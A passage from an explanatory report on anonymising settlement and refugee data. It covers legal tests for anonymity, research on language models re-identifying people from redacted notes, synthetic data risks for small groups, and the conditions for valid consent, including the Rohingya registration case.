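On 4 June 2026 the US government banned the bureau from using noise at all. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells it to prefer coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) and to use suppression only as a last resort. The department, which oversees the bureau, says its main aim is to give the public accurate information.

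The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that resemble real ones), according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The bureau calls the order a positive shift but acknowledges that it can mean publishing less about small areas and groups. At a conference in August, one of its officials said that small groups were the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* took the quotation from attendees' notes.

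Data users have objected strongly. The Association of Public Data Users warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that figures for rural and tribal areas may disappear or become too broad to use. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. Officials who need the details would have to apply for access and work in secure research facilities, which many small communities cannot afford. John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, who led its switch to differential privacy, expects that most political mapmakers would find the coarsened data unusable, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

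The association also argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and simple arithmetic supports this. If every final digit is equally likely, rounding to the nearest 5, as IRCC does, changes a count by 1.2 on average, while Laplace noise at epsilon 1 changes it by 1. However, rounding never changes a count by more than 2, while the noise does so about 14 per cent of the time. Readers can also see that a figure is rounded, but they cannot tell a noisy 7 from a true one. The government's argument about public trust is therefore reasonable, but its argument about accuracy is much weaker.

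The order has already caused delays. In August the bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the postponement a direct result of the order. The press kit for those results, the Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), came out on 29 October. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the survey's five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers, in January 2027.

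A lawsuit filed in 2025 and still unresolved challenged the 2020 census's use of differential privacy and its method for estimating how many people lived in places such as student housing. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, judges dismissed it in February 2026 as too late and dismissed a new complaint in July for lack of standing. That decision is now on appeal at the Supreme Court. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before that census.

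### When the law treats data as anonymous

Laws on anonymity don't set a value for k or epsilon. They ask how likely it is that someone could identify a person.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Whether data are anonymous depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, by the organisation or by anybody else. Cost, time and available technology matter, so data that are anonymous today may not be in ten years.

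In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified in *EDPS v SRB* whose means of identifying people count. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key linking the codes to the names. Several people complained that the board had not told them about Deloitte.

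The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. They were personal data for the board, which had the key, but for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the authors. The board still had to tell people about the recipients of their data, because that duty depends on the board's position when it collects the data. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

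If the invented agency were in the EU, giving a developer only codes would not remove its duty to tell clients about that developer. The same file could also be personal data for one recipient but not for another. A developer abroad might have no realistic way to identify the six Tigrinya speakers, while a partner organisation in their town could identify them in minutes.

Canada has several tests for whether information identifies someone. The federal Privacy Act, which binds Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), protects information about an "identifiable individual". In *Gordon v. Canada* (2008), the Federal Court asked whether there was a "serious possibility" of identifying someone from the information, alone or combined with other available information. A journalist had requested Health Canada's database of bad reactions to medicines, and the department released many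 fields but withheld the patient's province. The court agreed that the province could help to identify people when combined with the released fields.

Under Ontario's public-sector law, the test is whether there is a reasonable expectation that someone could identify the individual. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order to disclose how many registered sex offenders lived in each area of the province, as defined by the first three characters of the postal code. These areas are far smaller than a province, but the request was only for counts. The two cases are consistent because whether someone can be identified depends on how many other fields come with the location.

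Quebec has the most detailed rules. Information counts as anonymised there only if it is reasonably foreseeable, at all times, that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A regulation in force since 2024 requires an organisation to state its purpose, remove direct identifiers and analyse the risk of re-identification under the supervision of a qualified person. The analysis must consider whether someone could single a person out, connect records about the same person, or infer something about them. The organisation must show that this risk is very low, though not necessarily zero, and reassess it periodically.

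The rule about inference matters most for the six people. Their records could satisfy k-anonymity at k = 5 and still reveal that each of them faces eviction. Quebec's test should detect this risk, which k-anonymity does not measure.

Many settlement organisations in Ontario are non-profits that neither the province's public-sector privacy law nor the federal law for businesses fully covers, so their funding agreements may be the main source of their privacy obligations. They would still be wise to apply the strictest test, because a client who is identified faces the same risk whether or not either law applies.

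Under any of these tests, a file with town, language, sex and exact age would probably not be anonymous for the six. A file on all 60 Tigrinya speakers, with wide age bands and no town, is much more likely to be anonymous. But this assumes the agency knows which fields could identify someone, and in a worker's case notes the identifying detail could be in any sentence.

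## Anonymising case notes and making synthetic data

A table has a fixed list of fields, so an agency can decide which ones an outsider might know. Case notes have no such list. Suppose a settlement worker writes this about one of the six Tigrinya speakers in the small town:

> Selam left Eritrea to avoid conscription and taught maths in a refugee camp for four years. She cleans at the hotel on Main Street and wants to retrain as a nurse. Her landlord, who is also her manager, has told her to leave by June.

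Even if the agency deletes obvious identifiers such as "Selam" and "Main Street", anyone in town who knows a hotel cleaner who used to teach in a camp would still recognise her and learn that she is about to lose her home. The agency could also delete the camp, the job and the landlord, but that would make the note less useful, because those details are why a worker would refer her to a legal clinic and a course for nurses.

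### What a model can infer from redacted notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, measured how much identifying information remains in clinical notes after redaction. They took 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a large New York hospital and ran a standard tool to remove the 18 kinds of identifier listed in American health privacy rules, such as names, addresses and dates. They then trained small language models on some of the redacted notes to predict six facts about a patient or note, and tested the models on other patients' notes.

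The models got the patient's sex right more than 99.7 per cent of the time. For the patient's borough, the researchers scored how well a model ranked residents of a borough above non-residents, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect model scores 100.

| What the model could read | Score for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| The diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| The redacted note | 78.4 |
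| The original note | 82.8 |

Redaction therefore removed only about 14 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing.

Finding an individual was much harder. The researchers used the predictions to narrow down a list of patients, then picked one at random from those who matched. At best this would find the right patient 0.34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0091 per cent if they guessed the most common value for each fact instead of using the predictions.

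In the test, the attacker had a complete list of patients and plenty of notes to learn from, which few outsiders would have, but the models were small and could not look anything up. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34 per cent to all American city dwellers and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. That estimate seems much too confident, because the rate comes from one hospital. The rate is also an average, and the risk varies widely between patients because a random pick is much more likely to be right when only a few people match.

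### When a language model can search the web

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied more capable systems. They built tests with known answers, mostly using posts from the online forums Hacker News and Reddit. In some tests, they took users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles and removed the links. In others, they split one user's posts into two profiles and tried to match them again. In the most successful test, the system found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy.

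Another experiment used interviews, which are closer to case notes. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 in which the scientist discussed past research, and gave them to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and carry out several steps on its own. The agent proposed a name for the scientist in 11 of the interviews. The researchers judged nine of the names right and two wrong, but could not fully verify this.

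A web search would probably identify fewer newcomers than scientists. Scientists publish papers under their own names, often about the same projects they describe in interviews. Forum users who link to their LinkedIn profiles make little effort to stay anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their success rates. A refugee who cleans hotel rooms may have very little information about her online, and some of it may be in Tigrinya.

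However, official files often contain far more about newcomers. A refugee claim can include a long account of why someone fled, and an official with access to it could match it to a redacted case note without searching the web. The list of possible people may also be short, and Lermen and colleagues found that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls. A neighbour who knows the six Tigrinya speakers could identify the person without AI.

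The researchers argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is the lower cost. Their agent cost $1 to $4 per profile, so an agency can no longer assume that nobody would bother to investigate one client.

Wrong matches can also do harm. In a test on 338 Hacker News users, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly. If someone links a note about domestic violence to the wrong woman, she may face the consequences of another person's story.

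### Tools that remove names

Case notes are usually anonymised with software that finds and removes identifying words, but it can miss some of them and delete harmless words. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) tested several tools on 204 referral letters from doctors in Alberta, some of them scanned or handwritten. The real identifiers had been replaced with invented ones.

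| Tool | Identifying words it found | Share of deleted words that were identifying |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a free Microsoft tool | 76% | 17% |
| ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on medical notes | 93% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3, a large language model | 99% | 75% |

Llama had an advantage on these letters because the researchers had refined its instructions on a tenth of them. On American hospital summaries, it found 94 per cent of identifying words. ClinicalBERT did much better on the American summaries than on the Alberta letters, and 89 per cent of its deletions in the summaries were correct. An agency should therefore be wary of a supplier's accuracy figures until it has tested the tool on its own notes.

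Redaction can remove important facts by deleting harmless words. One check compares the diagnoses a model predicts from a note before and after redaction. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that this check usually misses changes to a patient's job or family situation. Those details are minor in many medical notes but make up a large part of settlement notes.

Tools that remove identifying details can also protect some groups less well than others. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, trained models on English-language hospital notes with American names, addresses and phone numbers, then replaced these with identifiers typical of people who speak other languages. One model, BERT, found 99 per cent of the American identifiers, but 83 per cent of the French, 80 per cent of the Mandarin and Hindi, 77 per cent of the Spanish and 75 per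 cent of the Bengali. The researchers found little difference between men's and women's names.

Suppose each note contains four identifying words and the tool misses each one independently of the others. If it finds 99 per cent of such words, it will leave at least one in about 4 per cent of notes, compared with about 68 per cent (1 − 0.75⁴) if it finds 75 per cent.

This problem seems fairly easy to fix. When the researchers trained BERT on identifiers from several languages, it found more than 99 per cent of the identifiers in each of the five languages tested. It still found at least 98 per cent when they left the tested language out of the training. That is encouraging for Tigrinya, although they did not test that language. They also left out Arabic, because the software that invented the identifiers had too few Arabic ones. The agency could insert invented Eritrean names and addresses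 into some sample notes and count how many the tool misses.

### The cost of stronger anonymisation

Even a tool that found every name would leave Selam's story intact. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system that tries to remove identifying details from such stories as well. AURA looks for details that could help identify the speaker and replaces them with vaguer ones, so "taught maths in a refugee camp" might become "worked in education before arriving". It then checks several rewritten versions for privacy and lost information.

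They tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had already linked to particular people. Three AI models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again:

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and similar identifiers with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| An earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
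| AURA, adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Replacing words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges for identified interviews come mainly from differences between the attacking models. All 53 interviews were known to be identifiable, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary interviews. The sample is also small, so even if an attacker identifies none of the 53, the true rate for similar interviews could be about 5 per cent, and a better model might identify more.

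With a fixed list of eight personal attributes, AURA kept 95 to 97 per cent of the facts about an interview's themes, but only about 72 to 75 per cent of the facts about the speaker's background. That loss may be acceptable for a researcher studying what newcomers find difficult, but it is a bigger problem for a referral tool, which relies on facts such as who has nursing experience and who has children.

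AURA's adapted version searches the web to work out which details are risky. Li and colleagues note that parts of the system can run on an organisation's own computers, but a web search based on a client's original notes could itself reveal something about her.

Adding random noise has not been an easy solution either. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, compared methods on 102 notes from intensive care patients. Noise alone badly damaged the notes. At the stronger privacy settings, fewer than ten of the labelled links between drugs and illnesses survived in the text, too few to train a model to recognise them. The only methods that left less than 10 per cent of the identifying details in place had a language model redact the notes first and then added noise. Many settings also used an epsilon so high that the mathematical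 privacy guarantee meant very little.

For most referral tools, it would probably be better to extract a few facts from the notes than to share the notes themselves. For example, a worker could record that a client missed classes because of night shifts, without sharing the rest of her story.

### How to make a synthetic client

A synthetic data generator learns patterns from real records and uses them to produce artificial ones. No artificial record belongs to a real person, but synthetic data may not avoid all these problems.

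Simple generators do this one field at a time. To create a client, the software might choose a language at random according to how common each one is, then a town based on the language, then a housing situation based on the town:

P(language, town, housing) = P(language) × P(town | language) × P(housing | town)

Suppose the invented agency has 200 clients in the small town. Twenty of them face eviction, including all six Tigrinya speakers. If the generator creates 12,000 clients, about 12,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 6 will be Tigrinya speakers in the town. But it has learned only that 10 per cent of people in the town face eviction, so on average only 0.6 of those six will face it. The records look realistic and the totals are about right, but the threatened evictions among Tigrinya speakers have nearly disappeared.

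The agency could fix this by making housing depend on both town and language. The generator would then learn that every Tigrinya speaker in the town faces eviction, and would reproduce this in the synthetic records. An employer could learn that a real Tigrinya-speaking worker there faces eviction as easily from the synthetic records as from the originals.

### Why artificial does not mean anonymous

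More complex generators use neural networks, which can memorise real records and reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, note that a very accurate generator may sometimes have to memorise unusual records. An attacker may also be able to work out a missing detail about someone, or whether their record was in the original data. If the data came from a domestic violence service, learning that someone's record was in it would be enough to put them in danger.

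This risk is higher for people in small groups. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews earlier research in which attacks succeeded more often against minorities and people with unusual records.

Many companies test privacy by measuring how similar the artificial records are to the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading suppliers rely only on such tests. A common version measures the distance from each artificial record to the nearest real one. The data passes if the distance that 5 per cent of the artificial records fall below is no smaller than it would be for a fresh set of real people. If six of the agency's 12,000 artificial records were almost exact copies of the six Tigrinya speakers, the data could easily pass, because the copies would make up only 0.05 per cent of the records.

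Ganev and De Cristofaro think differential privacy can give much better protection in suitable settings. This seems right for tables, although the noise could erase the six. Text is harder to protect. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, used models trained with differential privacy to write artificial clinical notes. Even at epsilon 1, a strict privacy setting, 27 of 1,304 notes contained protected details from the originals. Some of these matches could be coincidences, such as a common name, but a hospital could not publish the notes assuming that a low epsilon had removed every name.

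### Synthetic data can be worse for minorities

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested whether synthetic data are equally accurate for different groups. The study used nearly 490,000 records of Black and white people from the American Community Survey, with about ten white people for every Black person. For each pair of characteristics, such as education and income, it compared the share of people with each combination in the real and synthetic data. An error of 10 means that 10 per cent of the synthetic records would have to move to different categories to match the real shares.

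The table gives results for two of the methods, averaged here over men and women:

| Method | Error for white people | Error for Black people | White, groups modelled separately | Black, groups modelled separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, no privacy noise | 3.3 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| AIM, epsilon 1 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| MST, no privacy noise | 7.2 | 16.2 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| MST, epsilon 1 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 15.9 |

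Across the methods without privacy noise, the error for Black people was between about two and nearly four times the error for white people. Noise was therefore not the only cause. A generator has fewer Black people to learn from, and it may choose a set of relationships that fits the white majority better. (The version of AIM without noise was the researchers' own adaptation, which may be why it did worse than the version with noise.)

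Modelling each group separately narrowed the gap a lot when there was no noise. With noise added at epsilon 1, it barely helped these two methods, although it helped a third. More accurate tables did not always lead to better predictions. When the researchers trained models on the synthetic data to predict income, separate modelling helped with AIM but made the results for Black men much worse with MST. An agency would therefore have to test synthetic data on its intended task.

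Separate modelling would be a poor choice for the agency's 60 Tigrinya speakers. The survey data included over 40,000 Black people, but a generator trained on only 60 people would either learn very little or risk copying their records.

### The trafficking dataset

The best-known public-interest example comes from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, and Microsoft. IOM and its partners hold detailed records on people who have escaped human trafficking. Governments and charities want to learn from these records, but a trafficker who recognised a survivor from the records could come after that person.

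IOM's data platform first used k-anonymity, which meant leaving out a lot of useful data. Edge, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking*, proposed publishing artificial records instead. A combination of details could appear in these records only if a minimum number of real people, such as ten, shared it. They also published rounded counts from the real data so that users could check the artificial records. In one example, the artificial data undercounted Ukrainian men aged 39 to 47 who had been exploited in Russia, and anyone could see this by comparing the two counts.

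The first dataset came out in 2021 and represented more than 156,000 people. The second described over 17,000 victims and their accounts of more than 37,000 perpetrators, and added differential privacy so that the protection would hold across several releases. IOM says the third covered more than 206,000 people identified in 190 countries and territories. A fourth, in 2025, covered over 222,000.

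Differential privacy created a new problem because it often hides real combinations of details among invented ones. Microsoft gives the example of police being sent to patrol a trafficking route that nobody has observed. Its researchers therefore built a generator that limits how many combinations it can invent, and they still publish counts alongside the records.

This is a sensible design for studying broad patterns in a large dataset, but it would be much less useful for studying a very small group. If at least ten people had to share each combination, no artificial client could both speak Tigrinya and live in the small town. The data also cover only people whom an organisation identified and helped, so a country with few such organisations may have few records even if trafficking is widespread there.

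Ravn (2025) raises a broader objection in *Towards synthetic data justice for development*, warning of "synthetic-washing", in which trust in the privacy of artificial data distracts people from asking who controls a project and who benefits from it. The study relies on public documents and three interviews, so it is not strong evidence about how the datasets have affected survivors. But the objection applies even when privacy is protected, because perfectly anonymous data can still lead to more policing of a community that had no say in how the data would be used.

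### What synthetic records can replace

The agency could use synthetic records for many everyday tasks that don't require accuracy about small groups, such as checking that new software accepts its forms, training staff, or showing a developer what the data look like. A developer could also write an analysis using synthetic records and then ask the agency to run it on the real ones. Edge and colleagues trace this approach back to the statistician who first proposed synthetic data.

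Synthetic records are a poor basis for deciding whether a referral tool works for Tigrinya speakers. Suppose an agency generates 6,000 synthetic records from those of 60 real speakers. If the tool is wrong for 10 per cent of them, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the original 60. The extra precision is false because, as with copied records, the data still come from only 60 people, and the generator adds its own mistakes.

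Synthetic data also can't make up for people missing from the original records. Most people waiting for a decision on a refugee claim are missing from the federal settlement data, so a generator trained on those data can't learn what they need. A developer could write rules to create records for them, perhaps by assuming that they need the same help as accepted refugees but have less money. Testing a tool on those records would then only show how it performs if the developer's assumptions are right. Someone has to ask these people what they need, and they have to feel able to refuse.

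## Consent from people who depend on the service

A newcomer who needs somewhere to live may agree to anything the settlement worker asks. Her consent is valid only if she understands what will happen to her data and can refuse without losing anything. She also needs the capacity to decide, which a young child or someone who is seriously ill may lack. Her consent must be specific to each use of her data, and she must be able to withdraw it later.

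The EU's GDPR sets similar conditions, defining consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of someone's wishes (European Data Protection Board, *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, 2020). The person has to give it through a statement or a clear action, so a worker cannot simply tick the box for them. Under Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, consent is valid only if the person can reasonably understand the consequences (Gropp, *Protecting Data and Privacy Considerations*, presentation for settlement agencies, 2025). That law may not cover many non-profits, but its standard is sensible for them to follow.

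### What consent is not

In a notice at intake, IRCC informs a client that it will receive her details, but gives her no choice. If she then signs up for an English class, she agrees to receive a service, and the agency needs some of her details to provide it. The agency cannot infer from either step whether she would let a developer train a referral tool on her record.

Agreement to receive help is especially easy to treat as consent to other uses of a person's information. One risk Gropp lists is that a worker pastes a client's refugee story into a public AI tool to improve a letter to IRCC. The client wanted help with the letter, but she probably did not expect an AI company to receive her story.

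Consent is only one of six legal bases in the GDPR, which are the reasons the law accepts for using someone's data. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest and an organisation's legitimate interests. The law does not rank them or make consent the default, according to *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. An agency can therefore use data lawfully without consent if another basis applies. Even with consent, it can still break the law, for example by collecting details it does not need.

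### Testing the conditions on three people

| Condition | Newcomer at intake, with an interpreter | Child in a youth programme | Refugee registering for aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The interpreter may have no familiar phrase for "training a model" | An explanation that suits a 15-year-old may mean nothing to a six-year-old | The paperwork may be in a language she cannot read |
| Freedom to refuse | The worker who asks also arranges her housing help | A parent or youth worker may expect a yes | She needs to register to get food |
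| Capacity | She usually has it, though exhaustion or trauma may make a first interview a bad time to ask | It depends on the child's age and maturity, so a parent may have to decide | She usually has it, but illness or shock can affect it |
| Specificity | One signature may cover the class, the reports to IRCC and the AI tool | One form may cover trips, photographs and data | One interview may serve both aid and a government's other aims |
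| Withdrawal | She may not know whom to contact after moving to another city | She may not know that a parent agreed for her | The aid agency may be unable to recall data that a government already has |

The two adults can usually make decisions for themselves, and needing an interpreter does not make a Tigrinya speaker unable to consent. It is harder to ensure that they consent freely. If her husband is interpreting, she may be unable to ask whether he would see her answers. A professional interpreter is safer, although in a small community even a professional may know her family.

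When a worker asks a client for permission to train an AI tool on her answers, the worker can check her understanding by asking her to explain the request in her own words. If the client says, "You will use my answers to find me a class," she has understood the service but not the request. She needs to know that training the tool would mainly help future clients and that she can get her class whether or not she agrees.

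A parent's consent may not be enough to use a child's data. A teenager may have told a youth worker about violence at home, and the parent who signs the form may be the violent one. A parent's decision can also stay in effect after the child grows up. IRCC may keep settlement records for up to 21 years, so it could hold a nine-year-old's record until she is 30. An agency that wants to keep using a child's data should ask for her own consent when she is an adult.

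### Whether to rely on consent at all

Nejadgholi and colleagues want agencies to collect newcomers' data for AI only with explicit consent. They say people should be fully informed about how an agency will use their information and have control over it. The idea is attractive because officials have already made many decisions about refugees' lives without asking them.

Under Recital 43 of the EU's GDPR, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, consent should not be a valid basis for processing personal data when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Consent is also presumed not to be free if people must give it to receive a service that could be provided without it, or if they cannot agree to different uses of their data separately.

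The European Data Protection Board accepts that public authorities can sometimes rely on consent. In one of its examples, a landowner needs permits from two public bodies, which ask whether they may merge her files. She can freely agree because both will still process her applications if she refuses. In another example, a state school asks students whether it may print their photographs in a magazine. The board says an imbalance of power can also arise outside public authorities, so a non-profit that controls access to housing help should not assume that its clients feel free to refuse.

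By this standard, the invented agency could ask clients for consent to use their records for its referral tool, provided that it helped everyone equally whatever they answered. Clients would also have to believe this, which might be easier if someone other than their own worker asked them, after their first referrals were in place, and the worker never learned their answer.

Humanitarian guidance often recommends another legal basis, because someone who must hand over her data to get food has no real choice. The main alternatives cover different situations:

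| Basis | What it might cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vital interests | Recording who needs food or medicine after a disaster | It does not extend to building software that might help people later |
| Public interest | Registering refugees under a mandate set by law | The activity has to be necessary for that mandate |
| Legitimate interests | A charity's checks for fraud or computer viruses | The person's rights may outweigh the charity's interest |

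CartONG's *Legal bases for Data processing*, a guide for humanitarian organisations, points out that an organisation cannot rely on vital interests as its legal basis for using someone's health data if that person is able to consent. Article 6 of the GDPR, reproduced in ELIXIR Luxembourg's *Considered Background Documents*, bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

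An organisation that uses a legal basis other than consent still has to tell people what it is doing, assess the risks, show that it needs the data for the purpose and normally let people object. This can protect people better than asking for consent, because it makes the organisation responsible for judging the risks instead of leaving that to a client who has never seen the database.

The argument against including people's records unless they object is that being allowed to object gives them less say than being asked. Suppose an agency serves 60 Tigrinya speakers, of whom 30 would agree if asked, six would object if told they could, and 24 would do neither. The agency would have 30 records if it asked for consent and 54 if it relied on people to object. The 24 extra records would come from people who had expressed no view. Some of them may not mind, but others may not have understood the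 notice or may have been afraid to complain.

This objection is convincing, but asking for consent does not solve the problem if those 24 people would agree only because they feared losing help. It seems more honest for an agency to ask for consent only when it will accept a refusal, and to rely on another basis for uses of data it would carry out anyway, such as required reports to its funder. Consent is appropriate for the referral tool, because workers can help a client without using her record to build it.

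### The registration of Rohingya refugees

In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar. Registered refugees received a Smart Card, which they needed to get aid. Bangladesh also sent refugees' details to Myanmar's government so that it could decide whom to let return. By early 2021 Bangladesh had submitted at least 830,000 names, and Myanmar had reportedly agreed to take back about 42,000 people.

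Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) argues that UNHCR did not obtain proper consent to share Rohingya refugees' data. Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed or taken part in the registration.

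Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the card to get aid and had not mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar. One of them later looked at his receipt and found a tick in the "yes" box for sharing, although he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was only in English, which just three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked said he had agreed because he needed the card and did not think he could get it if he refused.

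Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return. Afraid of being sent back, they left their homes and hid in other camps. UNHCR nevertheless said its own monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. By the time of the report in June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to go back.

UNHCR denies that it failed to ask refugees for consent. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says that staff counselled refugees in their own languages and asked them separately whether their data could be shared with Myanmar. It adds that staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before getting a signature, and that families who refused could still get the same aid. In its reply to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR acknowledged that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

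The interviews cannot show how many of the roughly 800,000 refugees gave informed consent. The 24 refugees interviewed were not a random sample, since most were on the lists for return, and they were recalling events from about two years earlier. UNHCR could have helped settle the question by saying how many people refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority agreed. The receipt is stronger evidence, because the researchers saw it themselves. Refugees who could not read it would have been unable to notice a mistake in the record of their consent.

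Even if UNHCR's account is right, staff asked about Myanmar during the same registration that gave people access to food and health care. UNHCR's handbook warns against linking registration with voluntary return, because refugees may think aid depends on it. The agency replied that this rule covers registration for actual returns, not checks on who is eligible. That is a narrow reading, since a refugee who needs the card faces the same pressure in both cases. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting data for the two purposes in separate exercises, which seems right.

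### When the people who refuse are different

If people are free to refuse consent, the data will have gaps. Suppose the referral tool is wrong for 10 per cent of Tigrinya speakers, and half of the 60 decline to let the agency test it on their records. The margin of error rises from about 8 percentage points to about 11. The agency can probably accept that loss of precision, but only if the people who refuse are similar to those who agree.

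If the tool makes errors at a different rate for people who refuse to take part in a test than for those who agree, selective refusal will distort the result. For example, 30 of 60 people might agree and 30 refuse, with the tool wrong for three of those who agree and nine of those who refuse. The agency would measure an error rate of 10 per cent, when the true rate for all 60 was 20 per cent. Without assumptions about the people who refused, it could say only that the true rate was between 5 per cent, if the tool was right for all of them, and 55 per cent, if it was wrong for all of them.

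A woman with a violent husband may refuse consent because she is afraid he will find out what she told the agency, and she may also have the kind of complicated needs that a referral tool handles badly. But refusal does not always follow this pattern. A client with secure housing may feel confident enough to refuse, while one who faces eviction may agree to everything.

The evidence on language and ethnicity is mixed and mostly indirect. Newcomers who spoke neither English nor French were less likely to answer IRCC's Newcomer Outcomes Survey. But in the fairness-audit study, non-white job seekers were slightly more accepting of basic privacy protections than white job seekers. Neither result measures whether clients would let an agency reuse records it already holds, so the agency should not assume that a minority group will refuse more often.

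A detailed check for selective refusal would use the records of people who have just refused consent. Counting refusals by language is less intrusive, and the agency could tell clients about the count in advance. The agency should also count the people it never asked. If Tigrinya speakers were not asked because no interpreter was available, their missing records do not show what they wanted.

Refusals can also make the people who agree easier to identify. If three of the six Tigrinya speakers in the small town decline, and a neighbour knows which three agreed, the neighbour's chance of picking a particular person's record at random rises from 17 per cent to 33 per cent.

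### Tiered, renewable and paid consent

Tiered consent gives people a separate choice for each use. A client might let the agency test its tool on her intake answers but refuse to let a developer read her case notes. This fits the GDPR's preference for separate choices, and it may keep some people in the dataset who would refuse a single broad request. But a long list of options is tiring to go through with an interpreter, and the agency has to store each person's choices with their record so that nobody overlooks them.

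Some uses of a person's data are also hard to describe in advance. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who records audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could also imitate the actor giving financial advice or making a political endorsement. This difficulty is serious for an agency that wants to record clients' voices for an interpretation tool. It is less serious for a tool that can only suggest services from a fixed list, because a worker can show the client what the suggestions look like.

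Renewable consent means asking again after a set time or when the use changes. Human Rights Watch quotes a UNHCR guide on refugee status decisions that similarly requires staff to seek new consent each time they disclose information to a different third party, or use it for a purpose the person was not told about and would not reasonably have expected. Renewable consent suits newcomers because someone who agreed to everything in her first week may feel able to refuse a year later.

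Renewing consent every year loses people who move, change their phone numbers or do not reply. If 30 Tigrinya speakers agree and a fifth of those remaining drop out at each renewal, about 15 will be left after three years. Asking again only when the data's use or recipient changes would probably lose fewer people, and clients could still withdraw at any time.

Paid consent is common in commercial data collection. One example is FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony's AI research division released in 2025 for testing whether image software works equally well for different people. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Participants signed consent forms, described their own characteristics and received a median payment of 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

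Sony spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, most of which did not make it into the dataset, and about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total is about $74 per published image, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. A settlement agency could not afford anything similar, though it already has its clients' records and would not need to recruit people around the world.

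High pay can also put pressure on people who need money. About 71.5 per cent of FHIBE's images came from lower-middle-income economies, where it may be hard to turn down 12 times the minimum wage. But paying people nothing for data that helps a company would not obviously be fairer. The agency could reduce this pressure by paying clients a modest amount for the time they spend hearing the explanation, whether or not they consent.

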